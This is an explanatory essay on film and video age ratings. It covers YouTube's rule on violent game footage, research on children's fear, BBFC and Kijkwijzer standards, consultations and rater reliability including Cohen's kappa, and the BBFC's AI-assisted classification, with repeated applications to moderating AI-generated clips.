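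PC Gamer's *YouTube updates its policy on violent videogame clips* quotes YouTube's new rule, which covers footage "featuring realistic human characters" that focuses on torture or on mass violence against non-combatants. YouTube also considers how long the violence lasts. Only signed-in adults can watch an age-restricted video. The magazine expected the rule to affect mainly the *Grand Theft Auto* games, and suggested that a clip of hitting one pedestrian during a mission might be allowed, while a video about driving through crowds might not.

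The 2025 rule should leave ordinary combat in games largely unaffected, according to a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Hazel (2019), of Team YouTube, wrote on the company's support forum that YouTube might still restrict game videos focused solely on violence, particularly if they showed dismemberment or decapitation. The 2025 rule adds a test of how human the characters look.

The rule could be justified even if nobody mistakes a game for real life, because lifelike suffering probably upsets young viewers more than the same scene with blocky figures. The research on violent games gives little reason to expect that it also makes them violent. YouTube's stated aim for the earlier rule on human actors was to protect younger viewers, which can include sparing them distress.

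The rule also fails to cover a game in which the player slowly tortures a lifelike alien, even if the alien screams, begs and has a family. A board that judged tone would probably object to the scene for much the same reasons as it would if the victim were human.

YouTube's criteria would be less useful for generated clips than for video games. People in generated clips can look lifelike by default, so a test based on lifelike appearance might cover most violent clips with people in them. If an eight-second clip contains violence, that violence also tends to be its focus, because there is little time for anything else. Duration would be less useful too, because the violence lasts only seconds but often takes up much of the clip.

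YouTube generally leaves dramatised violence up if viewers can tell that it is fictional, as they usually can with game footage. They may not be able to tell with a lifelike generated clip of a street killing, and YouTube can remove the clip if neither the video nor its description explains that the killing is fictional.

For a company that runs a generator, the most useful part of the game rule is its description of the victims. Even in an eight-second clip, a reviewer can usually see whether the people being hurt are unarmed, tied up or running away. The reviewer learns more about the violence from this than from the quality of the rendering, and it applies equally well to the alien.

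## Audience age: what each threshold is meant to protect

An age rating predicts how children of a certain age will react to a film. A lifelike alien's face may frighten a four-year-old before anyone harms it, while a twelve-year-old may feel sorry for the alien and be upset when it begs for its life. Researchers have tested some of these predictions, mostly about fear, by showing children clips and asking how they felt.

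### What frightens children at different ages

Joanne Cantor's *Fear and the Media* reviews decades of this research, much of it her own. When her team asked parents which programmes had frightened their children most, 40 per cent of those with preschool children named *The Incredible Hulk*, a series about a mild-mannered man who turns into a monster and rescues people. The team then showed clips from it to children aged 3 to 5 and 9 to 11, according to Education Week (1996). The build-up frightened the older children, who were relieved when the Hulk arrived. The younger ones became more afraid when he arrived. Cantor's explanation is that they didn't understand the monster was still the same kind man.

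Another experiment used four versions of one story. The main character looked either pleasant and grandmotherly or grotesque, and she behaved either kindly or cruelly. When judging how nice she was and guessing what she would do next, preschool children relied more on her looks and less on her behavior than children aged 6 to 10 did.

Explaining that a film is only a story doesn't help the youngest children much. Cantor and Wilson (1984), in *Modifying fear responses to mass media in preschool and elementary school children*, found that instructions changed how 9- to 11-year-olds reacted to a scary film scene but not how 3- to 5-year-olds did. Cantor describes the same pattern with *The Wizard of Oz*. Telling children to remember that it wasn't real reduced fear in the older ones but not in preschoolers. Telling small children that a danger is unlikely has sometimes made them more frightened.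 Small children themselves have more faith in holding a blanket or getting something to eat than in explanations.

As children grow up, they worry less about monsters and more about things that could really happen, and later about abstract dangers. Older viewers are therefore sometimes more upset than younger ones, as they were by *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. During the Gulf War, news footage of exploding missiles frightened young children, while teenagers worried that the war would spread.

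For the Dutch study *Fright reactions to television* (2000), Valkenburg, Cantor and Peeters telephoned a random sample of 7- to 12-year-olds, and 31 per cent said that television had frightened them in the past year. CCAM's *television induced fear scale* lists the questions, which covered knife fights, murder, wars in other countries and children getting hurt, among other things. Valkenburg and three others also wrote a 2002 paper that *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents* (Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof, 2012) cites for the criteria behind Kijkwijzer, the Dutch rating system.

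Studies disagree on whether fear of television news rises or falls with age. When Cantor's team surveyed American parents of children up to about 12, the parents reported more fear in older children. In a telephone survey of 537 Dutch children aged 7 to 12, the younger ones reported fear more often. The difference may come from who answered the questions. Older children may not admit to a stranger that the news scares them, and parents may not notice when it scares a younger child. According to Cantor, parents usually report fewer frights than their children do, which is a problem for boards that rely on parents' opinions.

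Some frights last a long time. Harrison and Cantor asked more than 150 American students about films and programmes that had scared them when they were younger. According to the University of Michigan's *Scary movies, TV have lasting effects on youth*, 90 per cent remembered such a fright and about 26 per cent still felt some anxiety. These memories don't prove that the films caused the fear, since someone who was always nervous of deep water may now blame *Jaws*. But in an experiment by Cantor and Omdahl, children who had watched a dramatised drowning were less willing than others to go canoeing, so a film can cause this kind of fear, at least for a while.

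### How the rules on violence change from U to 18

The BBFC defines its two lowest ratings by the age of the child it has in mind. According to *Our Age Ratings*, a U film should be unlikely to unsettle a four-year-old, and a PG film should generally not unsettle a child of about eight. On its website for children, the BBFC explains that officers considering a PG think about eight-year-olds, including what children that age might already know.

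The ratings above PG depend less on whether a film might unsettle someone. The change is clearest in the rules in the BBFC's guide to violence.

| Rating | What the BBFC allows |
|---|---|
| U | Very mild violence that the context justifies, for example because it is comic, animated or wholly unrealistic |
| PG | Mild violence, with stronger moments if the context justifies them; only brief sight of blood |
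| 12A/12 | Moderate violence that doesn't dwell on detail; gory images only occasionally and with a reason |
| 15 | Strong violence, but no sustained focus on inflicting pain or on the victim's suffering |
| 18 | Almost anything, unless the Board thinks it risks harm to individuals or society |

At U and PG, the Board tries to keep children from being frightened or copying dangerous behaviour. It rarely allows domestic abuse at either rating, because children should feel safe at home. It is also unlikely to allow wrestling programmes, because the public worries that young children will imitate them. In *Wonka*, a bungling policeman repeatedly pushes the hero's head into a fountain, delivers his warning while Wonka is underwater and can't hear it, and then apologises. The joke kept the film at PG, but it couldn't get a U because holding someone's head underwater is dangerous and the scene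 shows it in too much detail.

At 12A, the Board mostly considers how much injury the audience sees. *Shang-Chi and the Legend of the Ten Rings* has crunching body slams, and one soldier lands upside down with a sound like breaking bones. The Board passed the film at 12A because the action moves fast, dust hides the worst of it, and the camera doesn't linger on injuries.

The step from 15 to 18 depends less on the amount of gore than on the kind of violence. The Board gave a 15 to *The Suicide Squad*, a comedy about supervillains that includes beheadings and a humanoid shark that tears people apart. It gave an 18 to *Once Upon a Time… in Hollywood*, in which one of the heroes slams a woman's head against walls and furniture until much of her face caves in. Both films are darkly comic, but the shark is plainly a fantasy, while the beating shows a man hurting one person for far longer than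 he needs to. A reviewer who only counted the dead and mutilated might well have rated *The Suicide Squad* higher.

Below 18, a film has to suit the age group, while at 18 the Board presumes that adults may choose for themselves. A generator company that scores violence from one to five and sets a maximum for each age group would lose these distinctions. A single number can't specify both that a clip for small children needs reassurance and that one for 15-year-olds must not dwell on pain.

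Research on fear raises a doubt about the U rating. The Board treats wholly unrealistic violence as milder, which makes sense for a ten-year-old, but a four-year-old gets little comfort from knowing that a monster isn't real. The Board partly allows for this by expecting children's films to balance scary scenes with something reassuring, but a line of dialogue may not be enough. Cantor reports that explanations work better on young children when combined with a visual demonstration, so showing the monster gently patting a dog would probably help more than having someone call it friendly.

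The same problem can arise when a nursery teacher asks a generator for a friendly monster and gets one with a hideous face. The input check will pass the request, so somebody has to judge the monster's appearance in the finished clip.

### Adding a rating for young teenagers

Before 1984, American ratings had nothing between PG and R. A film too rough for most seven-year-olds but fine for most 13-year-olds had to be rated one or the other. PG-13 filled this gap with a stronger warning to parents, though cinemas could still admit younger children.

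Britain had a similar gap between PG and 15, which it filled in 1989 with the 12 certificate. This barred younger children altogether. *Batman* was the first film to get a national 12 certificate, although some councils gave it a 15. Distributors liked the certificate because they could sell younger teenagers tickets to films that might otherwise have been rated 15. Cinemas were less keen, because they had to check children's ages and could lose their licences if they let in anyone too young.

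12A kept the threshold at 12 but let parents decide about younger children. The BBFC consulted for two years and tested the idea in Norwich from October 2001 to January 2002, under the name PG-12. It chose Norwich because the city is fairly isolated, so few children would travel there to get into a film. This work came before *Spider-Man* was released in 2002, so contrary to popular belief, the Board did not introduce 12A for that film. Several councils did overrule the film's 12 rating to let younger children in, which showed that some councils wanted the change. The first film to receive a 12A was *The Bourne Identity*.

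Neither board could have got the exact age from the research on fear. Research comparing 3- to 5-year-olds with 9- to 11-year-olds gives good reason to treat the two groups differently, but it can't show whether the next threshold should be 12 or 13. A new category can loosen the system as well as tighten it. For example, a 12 rating keeps an eight-year-old out of a film that would have been a PG, but it lets a 13-year-old into one that would have been a 15.

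### Who makes the decision

An advisory rating, such as PG or PG-13, leaves the decision to parents. An accompanied rating, such as 12A or the American R, also lets parents decide, but an adult must accompany the child. A compulsory rating removes that choice, so a father can't take his daughter to a 15-rated film at a British cinema a week before her 15th birthday, however mature she is.

The age on the label isn't always the legal limit. The cinema chain Pathé tells Dutch customers that anyone aged 16 or over with identification can see a film rated 18. Staff have to turn away younger teenagers, but for 16- and 17-year-olds the rating is only advice.

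An accompanied rating protects a child only if the adult helps. Cantor describes an experiment in which older siblings often tried to comfort younger ones during a scary film and sometimes succeeded. For a five-year-old at a 12A film, holding a parent's hand will probably help more than a whispered explanation. The parent can also take the child home, but a parent who has been looking forward to the film may be slow to leave.

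Compulsory ratings work only if somebody checks ages. Gosselt and his colleagues report that Dutch retailers generally ignored the age limits when they sold or rented films and games to minors. An 18 label on an AI-generated clip is likewise only advisory if nobody checks the viewer's age.

### Why films may get higher ratings at home

A board has reason to be stricter about home video than about cinemas, because at home a younger sibling can walk in halfway through a film, and a teenager can replay one scene many times or watch it without the rest. These reasons apply most strongly to scenes such as the rape in *Straw Dogs*.

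The case is weaker for ordinary frights. A child scared at home can switch the film off or leave the room, which is harder in a cinema. Replay may even help, because Cantor found that gradual exposure to frightening images in a safe setting makes children less afraid. In one experiment, children who had first seen a realistic rubber tarantula reacted less strongly to a film scene full of tarantulas.

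Some films were rated higher on video because of a gap in the rating system, not because of how people watch at home. Until July 1994, Britain had no 12 certificate for videos, because the video trade thought it would confuse customers. A film rated 12 in cinemas therefore had to become a 15 or a PG on video, sometimes with cuts. The comedy *Uncle Buck* got a 15, which came down to 12 when the distributor resubmitted it. Today, a 12A film usually becomes a 12 on disc, so a nine-year-old who could see it in a cinema with his mother can't buy the disc himself, though she can buy it for him.

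Different ratings for the same film also make the system harder to use. In the BBFC's latest consultation, 81 per cent of people wanted consistent ratings across cinemas, discs and streaming. A board that rates a film higher for home viewing than for cinemas should therefore be able to identify a scene that is worse when watched at home. Generated clips give reviewers less to compare, because people mostly watch them on their own devices.

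### Age as a stand-in for maturity

Children of the same age differ a great deal. About a third of the Dutch children said that television had frightened them in the past year. The BBFC concedes that nobody can predict what might affect a particular child. An age limit of 15 will keep out some 14-year-olds who could handle the film and admit some 15-year-olds who will have nightmares.

Boards use age anyway because a cinema can check a date of birth but not maturity. Age works well enough for advisory ratings, since parents can make allowances for their own child, but less well for compulsory ones, which prevent parents from doing so. Adding more thresholds helps only a little. An older NICAM brochure lists five Dutch age ratings, and there are now seven, with 14 and 18 added. The 14 rating separates 13-year-olds from 14-year-olds, but all 13-year-olds still face the same limits, however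 timid or bold they are.

Age ratings are also based on the assumption that a film becomes safer for viewers as they get older. *The Day After* upset older children more than younger ones, and New Zealand's censors thought *13 Reasons Why* was riskier for some older teenagers. A minimum age can't reflect this, but with content advice, parents can learn that a film is about nuclear war or suicide and consider whether it suits their child.

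### Whether restrictive labels attract children

An 18 label may attract more underage viewers if it makes a film seem more exciting, which researchers call the forbidden-fruit effect. Cantor tested this at the University of Wisconsin by giving people a dull summary of an invented film. Boys wanted to see the film more when they believed it was rated R rather than PG, according to the university's *Movie ratings rated PG for "Poor Guide"*.

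Several other experiments also found that restrictive age labels can attract children. In 2008, Nije Bijvank and colleagues asked 310 Dutch children aged 7 to 17 to rate descriptions of invented video games. HealthDay reports that children of all ages were keener on games with restrictive age labels, and that violence labels especially attracted boys. A review by Bushman and Cantor, summarised by Gosselt's team, found that labels put off children under about 8 and attracted older ones. The average effect was 0.25 for males and practically zero for females. *Gender differences in pre-adolescent reactance to age-categorized television advisory labels* found that, among 203 American pupils in the fourth and fifth grades, boys preferred programmes too old for them, while girls preferred suitable ones. The pupils were also poor at telling the rating codes apart.

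Gosselt and colleagues suspected that the design of the experiments had produced much of the effect. Most participants had read a short description beside a conspicuous label, sometimes printed in bold capitals between asterisks, whereas a real DVD has a large picture on the front and a small age symbol. In an earlier experiment with real album covers, a warning about explicit lyrics had made the albums less attractive.

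Researchers showed 657 Dutch pupils, aged 9 to 11 or 13 to 15, the covers of real but little-known DVDs or games, and randomly varied the age and content symbols on them. The pupils rated how attractive the products were on a ten-point scale. The average was 6.01 for products marked as too old for them, 6.02 for products marked as suitable and 6.00 for those with no age label. The age labels had no effect even on the 270 pupils who were most rebellious and most fond of thrills. Warnings about violence, sex and bad language made the products slightly less attractive to the younger group, which scored them 6.12 with the warnings and 6.45 without.

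This is better evidence about discs in a shop than the earlier experiments, but the pupils judged the covers alone at a laptop, without friends to impress, and some may not have noticed the symbols. None of them had to choose something to watch. A label may well attract children when it is prominent and they know little else about the film, but have no effect when it is one small symbol on a busy cover.

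Video platforms often hide restricted clips behind a blurred picture and a large age warning. This display is much more like the experiments in which labels attracted children than the one with real covers. A company could avoid this effect by leaving restricted clips out of children's feeds, so they never see the warning.

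## How the standards are revised and applied consistently

A 12 on one film may not mean the same as a 12 on another, though parents assume it does. Public opinion shifts over the years, and two examiners can judge the same scene differently. Boards consult the public every few years to keep up with changes in opinion. They use training, questionnaires, spot checks and, recently, software to keep their staff's judgments consistent.

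### How the BBFC consults the public

The BBFC's last three sets of guidelines date from 2014, 2019 and 2024. The BBFC's *Classification Guidelines public consultation 2019* (2019) describes the research behind the 2019 set. Researchers first held 32 two-hour focus groups, 26 with adults and six with teenagers. Participants watched three or four films in advance, then discussed clips that BBFC staff had chosen to highlight particular issues, such as violence or sex references. The researchers then carried out a survey of 10,091 interviews to find out how widely the public shared the groups' concerns.

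The survey combined five samples. One represented the adult population, including many people with no interest in film ratings. Another consisted of adults who had seen at least one of 62 recent films, and interviewers questioned them at home. Two more covered teenagers and teachers. The last consisted of users of the BBFC's website and app who chose to take part. Most of them were men, and many of the website's visitors were film enthusiasts or professionals with strong views about the Board, so it made sense to analyse their answers separately.

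Among the film viewers, 92 per cent agreed with the ratings of the films they had seen. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people without strong feelings will probably accept the rating a film already has. Asking people to rate the films without telling them the Board's rating would have been a harder test. The disagreements are more informative. They were most common for films rated 15, and the adults who objected usually wanted a higher rating. Teenagers thought the 15 rating was too strict, unsurprisingly, since it excludes the younger ones.

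For the 2024 guidelines, the Board hired We Are Family, a research agency that specialises in children and families. The research involved 12,000 people and included an online survey, focus groups, film screenings, and film parties at which teenagers watched with their friends. The agency tested scenes of sexual violence in an online community, where people could discuss them more openly. It used 33 feature films, about 30 trailers and about 150 clips. David Austin, the Board's chief executive, writes in *Changing with the times* (2024) that the researchers were particularly interested in material on the border between two ratings, and asked people which rating they would choose and why.

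Surveys should focus on borderline material, because it's already clear that a torture scene doesn't belong in a U-rated film. Austin reports that people regularly preferred the higher rating for borderline violence, but the survey method may explain part of that preference, in ways a larger sample wouldn't correct. People who watch only a clip don't see the rest of the film, which might soften it. They may also be more cautious when a researcher asks about children in general than when their own daughter wants to see a film with her friends.

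Suicide and self-harm had risen to second place among people's concerns, behind sexual violence and ahead of sex, other violence and drugs. However, people broadly supported the Board's existing ratings for films about suicide and asked for a clear warning, so strong public concern about a subject does not always mean people want stricter age limits.

The BBFC reports that 90 per cent of parents trust its ratings all or most of the time, compared with 83 per cent five years earlier. The Board used a different agency and mix of methods for each survey, so some of this rise may not be real.

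### What changed in 2019 and 2024

| Year | Subject | Change | Direction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Sexual violence at 12A | A film may only imply rape | Tighter | People wanted higher ratings for some depictions of rape |
| 2019 | Sexual violence and threat at 15 | No detailed or prolonged rape, and no strong, sustained focus on sexual threat | Tighter | The same |
| 2019 | Realistic terrorism, self-harm and similar dangers | None | Unchanged | Such scenes made people anxious, but the existing standards already reflected this |
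| 2024 | Violence at every rating | Borderline scenes may go up a rating if they are intense, dark, bloody, sadistic or distressing | Tighter | People preferred the higher rating for such scenes |
| 2024 | Sex scenes at 12A | Long, detailed or rough scenes, or scenes with nudity, are more likely to get a 15 | Tighter | People thought some scenes at 12A went too far |
| 2024 | Language at PG | Words such as "bitch" and "dick" may require a 12A | Tighter | Parents feared that children would repeat them |
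| 2024 | Cannabis at 12A | More acceptable if it is not detailed, glamorised or frequent | Looser | People had become more relaxed about it |
| 2024 | Solvent misuse | Treated more like other drugs | Looser | People found the old policy too cautious, and experts supported a change |
| 2024 | Sex references at 15 | Some stronger references allowed, especially comic ones | Looser | People were content with them |
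| 2024 | Trailers, mainly up to 12A | In some cases, a single use of strong language at 12A | Looser | People were comfortable with it |

The 2019 changes were narrow, but they would raise the ratings of some well-known films. Melon Farmers, a website that campaigns against censorship, compares the old and new wording. Under the 2014 guidelines, a 12A film could show sexual violence if the depiction was brief, discreet and justified by context. From 2019, a 12A film could only imply rape. Screen Daily named *The Duchess* and *The Kite Runner*, both of which include a rape, as 12A films that would now get a 15 unless the distributor cut them. *Wind River* and *Red Sparrow* would go from 15 to 18.

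According to the law firm Wiggin, realistic scenes of terrorism or self-harm bothered people in that consultation because viewers, especially young ones, could imagine such things happening to them. The Board left its standards for these scenes unchanged because the research suggested that they already matched public attitudes.

Kermode (2024), in *New BBFC guidelines published*, describes the 2024 revision as a change of course after three decades of gradually relaxing standards. That is broadly fair, but the Board had already become stricter about sexual violence five years earlier, and several of the 2024 changes were relaxations. Austin calls the changes "relatively minimal". The public had become less tolerant of violence and swearing but more tolerant of cannabis and dirty jokes. A company couldn't follow both shifts with a single strictness setting in its safety policy.

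The Board consulted experts as well as the public before it relaxed the rule on solvents. This was sensible, because a survey can measure what people will tolerate, but not whether a scene of someone inhaling from an aerosol can would lead a child to try it. Decisions about swearing at PG need less expert advice, because if parents don't want their children to repeat a word, their opinion is most of the evidence a board needs.

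### Why *Mary Poppins* went from U to PG

When a distributor resubmits an old film, the BBFC judges it by the guidelines now in force. In February 2024 it raised the rating of *Mary Poppins* (1964) from U to PG for a sixtieth-anniversary cinema release. The BBFC's *Meeting of the Statutory Classifiers* (2024) attributes the change to a single word, which the film uses twice.

In *Mary Poppins*, Admiral Boom, who believes he commands a ship, asks a boy whether he is off to defeat "hottentots". Later he sees chimney sweeps with sooty faces dancing on a roof, shouts that hottentots are attacking, and launches fireworks at the sweeps. White Europeans once used the word for the native peoples of southern Africa, and CNN's *'Mary Poppins' gets a new age rating in the UK* calls it a racial slur. Nobody in the film objects to the word, and the guidelines made discriminatory language unlikely to be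 acceptable at U unless the film clearly disapproved of it.

The Board acknowledged the historical context of *Mary Poppins*. But the Board's allowance for dated attitudes is meant for old films that are unlikely to appeal to children, and this film does appeal to them.

The decision made news around the world, and Austin had to defend it live on the BBC. A PG doesn't keep any child out of the cinema, and the content advice, "discriminatory language", lets parents decide whether to talk about it. The decision is still easy to mock, because many British children will never have heard the word and some won't realise that it refers to people. But if the Board had ignored its own rule for a much-loved film, it would have strengthened the accusation that it favours some films over others.

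For a study of discrimination on screen, the BBFC had 70 people watch clips and answer questions, and 20 people give longer interviews. It deliberately included more people from minorities than a representative sample would, because a representative sample of 70 would contain very few of the people most affected by racist language. The sample is too small to show what the whole country thinks, but it suits a study of how such language affects its targets.

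The Board reviews old films only when somebody submits them, so discs rated 15 in 1990 and discs rated 15 last month can be on sale together, though the ratings may not mean the same thing. Companies that test video generators have a similar problem with their collections of labelled clips. If a company changes its policy but not the labels, a check that correctly applies the new policy will appear to make errors. Recording the policy version used for each label would at least show which clips need another look.

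### Gun violence and ratings creep

Standards can also drift without an announced change. Ratings creep happens when a rating category gradually comes to allow stronger content. The best-known evidence for it is about guns in American films rated PG-13.

For their 2013 study in *Pediatrics*, Brad Bushman of Ohio State University and his colleagues took half of the 30 top-grossing films of each year from 1950 to 2012, 945 films in total, 420 of them from 1985 onwards. Trained coders divided each film into five-minute segments and recorded whether each contained violence, according to HealthDay's *Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies Has Tripled Since 1985*. For the films since 1985, they also recorded guns in the violent segments. Newsday's *Gun violence in PG-13 movies tripled since 1985, study finds* reports that the study counted any hand-held weapon that fires bullets or energy beams as a gun.

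In 1985, the first full year of the PG-13 rating, popular PG-13 films contained about as much gun violence as films rated G and PG, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, whose researchers worked on the study that measured it. By 2012, gun violence in PG-13 films had more than tripled and exceeded that in R-rated films. Ohio State University's *Gun Use in PG-13 Movies Has More than Tripled Since 1985* (2013) notes that it did not rise in the other categories. *The continuing rise of gun violence in PG-13 movies, 1985 to 2015* later extended the work and put the earlier increase at "more than doubled". The increase was large on either figure, but the numbers for a single year are shaky because 15 films split among four ratings leave only a few in each.

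The study shows that PG-13 films changed, but not that the raters did. The industry's standard for PG-13 permits violence but generally not violence that is "both realistic and extreme or persistent". Recording whether a five-minute segment contains a gun doesn't measure how realistic or bloody the violence is. The figures could have risen because raters became more lenient about the same scenes. They could also have risen because studios made more bloodless action films, such as superhero and science-fiction films full of energy beams, that would have got a PG-13 in 1985 as well. Studios have a reason to make these films because teenagers can buy tickets to them without a parent.

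Today's raters could judge the films of 1985 without being told the original ratings, which would help to separate these explanations. The BBFC does something similar whenever a distributor resubmits an old film, and some ratings have fallen, such as that of *Enter the Dragon*, which went from 18 to 15. But distributors have more reason to resubmit a film if they expect a lower rating, so these cases probably exaggerate how much the Board has relaxed its standards.

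The boards argue that even if raters became more lenient, public standards changed too. CARA's ratings are meant to reflect what parents think now, so a rating based on 1985 standards would be wrong. But parents get used to what they see. If PG-13 films slowly become more violent, parents may come to regard the new level as normal and will then approve of it in surveys, even though none of them asked for the change.

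The BBFC's 2023 consultation suggests that audiences don't always become more tolerant of violence as they see more of it. After years of seeing violent films at 12A and 15, British audiences asked for stricter ratings for some of the violence. A board would still do well to keep a fixed set of old scenes and have new staff rate them every few years, so that it can tell deliberate changes in its standards from accidental ones.

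Bushman suggested that films showing gun violence should perhaps be rated R. Under his definition of a gun, *Star Wars* would then get the same rating as *Saw 3D*. This would make the ratings more consistent but much less useful to parents.

### How Kijkwijzer turns answers into a rating

Dutch coders answer questions about a film but do not choose its age rating. New coders must pass an exam before they can use the questionnaire, according to NICAM's *Info Kijkwijzer 2014* (2014). The questionnaire covers six subjects: violence, fear, sex, discrimination, drug or alcohol abuse, and coarse language. A program works out an age for each subject, and the highest becomes the film's rating, according to Kijkwijzer. Up to three symbols beside the rating show which subjects led to it.

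An adventure film might have a fistfight, a long chase through a dark tunnel and a kiss. If the coder's answers produced a 9 for violence, a 12 for fear and "all ages" for sex, the film would get a 12 with the symbol for fear. If the coder had also reported a nasty injury that raised the age for violence to 12, the film would still get a 12, but with the symbols for both fear and violence.

Anyone can trace such a rating back to the answers that produced it, so people who dispute the rating can argue about a specific answer, such as whether the injury is visible. The drawback is that the program can't take account of cumulative impact across subjects, which an examiner at the BBFC can. A film that reaches 12 for violence, fear and sex gets the same age rating as one that reaches 12 for fear alone.

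Reliability here means that different coders give the same answers. *Evaluatie NICAM* (Mulder, van Mil and colleagues, 2020), a review of the system, reports two ways of measuring it. Each year NICAM has its roughly 300 coders rate the same film or television episode and compares their answers with its own. It also spot-checks the ratings coders give in their normal work.

| Share that matched NICAM's own classification | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
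|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coders in the annual test | 74% | 63% | 85% | 77% |
| Spot checks of cinema films | 100% | 100% | 87% | 93% |
| Spot checks of television | 90% | 92% | 90% | 86% |
| Spot checks of video on demand | 67% | 87% | 71% | 89% |

Mulder and colleagues conclude that the ratings are reliable, partly because most coders pass the annual test. That conclusion is generous for a year in which more than a third failed. But each test uses only one film or episode, so a hard choice could explain a bad year. Coders who fail must retake the test.

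The swings in the spot checks are hard to interpret without knowing how many titles NICAM checked. In 2019 it agreed with the Dutch media regulator to use a random sample of 180 titles. If 90 per cent of all ratings are right, a sample that size will usually give a figure between about 86 and 94 per cent, so it can detect a serious decline but not a small one.

The spot checks also show that complaints uncover few of a board's mistakes. In 2018 coders rated 8,092 works. NICAM received 251 complaints about ratings and changed 29, or 0.36 per cent of all the ratings that year. If roughly one rating in ten was wrong, as the spot checks suggest, there were about 800 errors, and nearly all of them went uncorrected. Some were probably minor, but a company that estimates its error rate from users' reports is likely to think its safety system is much better than it is.

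Even perfect reliability wouldn't show that the age ratings are right, because a badly designed questionnaire would lead every coder to the same wrong answer. NICAM's scientific committee has declared the questionnaire valid, but it also advises on the questions, so it was partly evaluating its own work. NICAM also compares its ratings of 48 films a year with those in five other countries. In the period under review, it re-examined its own rating wherever they differed and didn't change any. This comparison is a weak test because other boards consider context and suitability, while NICAM considers only possible harm.

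*Evaluation of Classification System* (Steenmeijer, 2004) reports that a Dutch parents' association publicly named ten films that it said were rated too low, which led the government to evaluate the system. Such objections are useful because they come from people who had no part in writing the classification questions.

### Cohen's kappa, or agreement beyond chance

The Dutch percentages make no allowance for luck. Two reviewers who approve nearly every clip will agree most of the time even if they never watch the clips. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

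κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned grades at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often.

Suppose two reviewers grade 100 generated clips as allowed or blocked. Both allow 86 and both block 4. Each also blocks 5 clips that the other allows. They agree on 90 clips, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.90. Each allows 91 per cent and blocks 9 per cent, so by chance they would both allow 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.828 of the clips and both block 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.008, which makes the expected agreement, pₑ, about 0.836. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.39. It is low because the reviewers agreed on only 4 of the 14 clips that at least one of them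 blocked.

This problem affects film ratings less because there are more categories. According to the BBFC, 45 per cent of cinema films in 2025 got a 15, 35 per cent a 12A and 4 per cent an 18, which leaves 16 per cent for U and PG. Two examiners who assigned ratings at random in these proportions would agree about a third of the time. If they actually agreed on 80 per cent of films, their kappa would be about 0.7. That is much better than the clip reviewers' 0.39, although the clip reviewers agreed more often.

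Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad, which doesn't suit age ratings. Two examiners who choose 12 and 15 nearly agree, while two who choose U and 18 are far apart. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight. In a common version, the weight is the square of the number of steps between the two grades, so a 12 against an 18 counts four times as much as a 12 against a 15.

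Kappa also depends on the mix of items. If the two clip reviewers had still disagreed about 10 clips in 100, but each had blocked half the set, kappa would have been 0.80. A company could therefore raise its score by adding clips that are obviously forbidden to the test, without its reviewers getting any better. It could also raise the score by letting reviewers skip difficult clips and leaving those clips out of the calculation. Missing grades are a large enough problem that de Raadt (2020) gave them two chapters of a doctoral thesis on kappa.

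### Streaming services that rate their own programmes

The BBFC can't watch everything that streaming services release, so it lets some of them rate their own programmes by its guidelines. Netflix was the first, and its whole British catalogue now carries BBFC ratings. Amazon's Prime Video began with a 12-month pilot and moved to full self-rating in July 2025. The BBFC audits Prime Video's decisions and regularly trains its staff. HBO Max is due to do the same for its future releases.

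The Board's 2025 annual report announcement states that 96 per cent of parents find the ratings on Netflix helpful, and 77 per cent trust them more because they know the ratings are based on BBFC standards. It doesn't report how often the audits find a rating that is too low. NICAM's figures are less favourable than these survey results, but they are much better evidence of whether companies rate their own products accurately, because parents can't easily tell that a programme they haven't seen has the wrong rating.

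A service has a commercial reason to rate a programme low, since more people can then watch it. It also has a reason to be careful, because a scandal over a children's series would cost it far more than it would earn from a few extra viewers. Random audits are a sensible way to counter the incentive to rate low, provided that the service can't predict which titles the Board will check.

In March 2024 the Board also approved a 12-month trial in which other streaming services could reuse ratings issued by its self-rating partners. This helps parents because a film keeps the same rating across services. But a mistake by a partner such as Netflix can also spread to services that never reviewed the film, so shared ratings should probably be audited more often than others.

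### How the BBFC uses AI

Before HBO Max opened in Britain on 26 March 2026, the BBFC had to rate the service's entire catalogue. *BBFC deploys AI tool to classify HBO Max library* (Roseveare, 2026) describes the Board's first AI tool, which it used for this work. The tool noted violence, nudity, bad language and other issues for people to review. Compliance Officers then decided the ratings and wrote the content advice. The work took six months. The Board estimates that it would previously have required 1,570 officer working days.

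These two figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show how much work the tool saved. Six months contain about 125 working days, so 12 or 13 full-time officers could have done 1,570 days of work in that time without AI. Calculating the saving requires the number of days officers spent on the catalogue with the tool, which the Board's announcement doesn't include.

In 2023, while testing a prototype built with Amazon Web Services, the BBFC reported possible time savings of 60 per cent. With that saving, the HBO Max catalogue would have taken about 630 officer days.

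The prototype identified content issues with 80 per cent accuracy. The later tool may well be better, but the Board gives no accuracy figure for it, describing its technology only as tested for reliability on the main content issues. The prototype's figure also doesn't separate issues the tool missed from issues it flagged wrongly. An officer can dismiss a false alarm in seconds. A missed stabbing is more serious, especially if officers watch only the scenes the tool has marked. If they watch everything, they will catch the stabbing, but the tool will save them less time.

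The division of labour fits what the tool can do. Software can be good at finding every F-word in 70 episodes of a drama, which tired people do badly. The Board left its officers to judge whether the drama treats its villain as a hero, which depends on the whole series. It would be useful to know how often the officers overruled the tool, and whether they did so less over time, because people tend to stop checking a machine that is usually right.

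The Board is developing two further tools through a subsidiary, BBFC Technology. One of them, Mira, scans a video and records the type, strength and timing of each issue, without reference to any country's rules. The Board received a government grant of £988,856 to turn Mira from a proof of concept into a product between October 2025 and September 2026. It intends Mira for social media videos as well as films, which would make the tool's task similar to checking a video generator's output.

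CLEARD starts where Mira stops, converting a description of a film's content into age ratings for several countries. It learns its rules from how issues in one country's ratings correspond to those in another's. In the pilot the BBFC (2025) announced, an expert produced the description from one viewing. Film Stories' *BBFC clarifies potential use of generative AI in streaming classification* adds that a streaming service's existing labels could serve as the description, so nobody would have to watch the film again. The BBFC offers a country's ratings only once any regulator that must approve them has done so.

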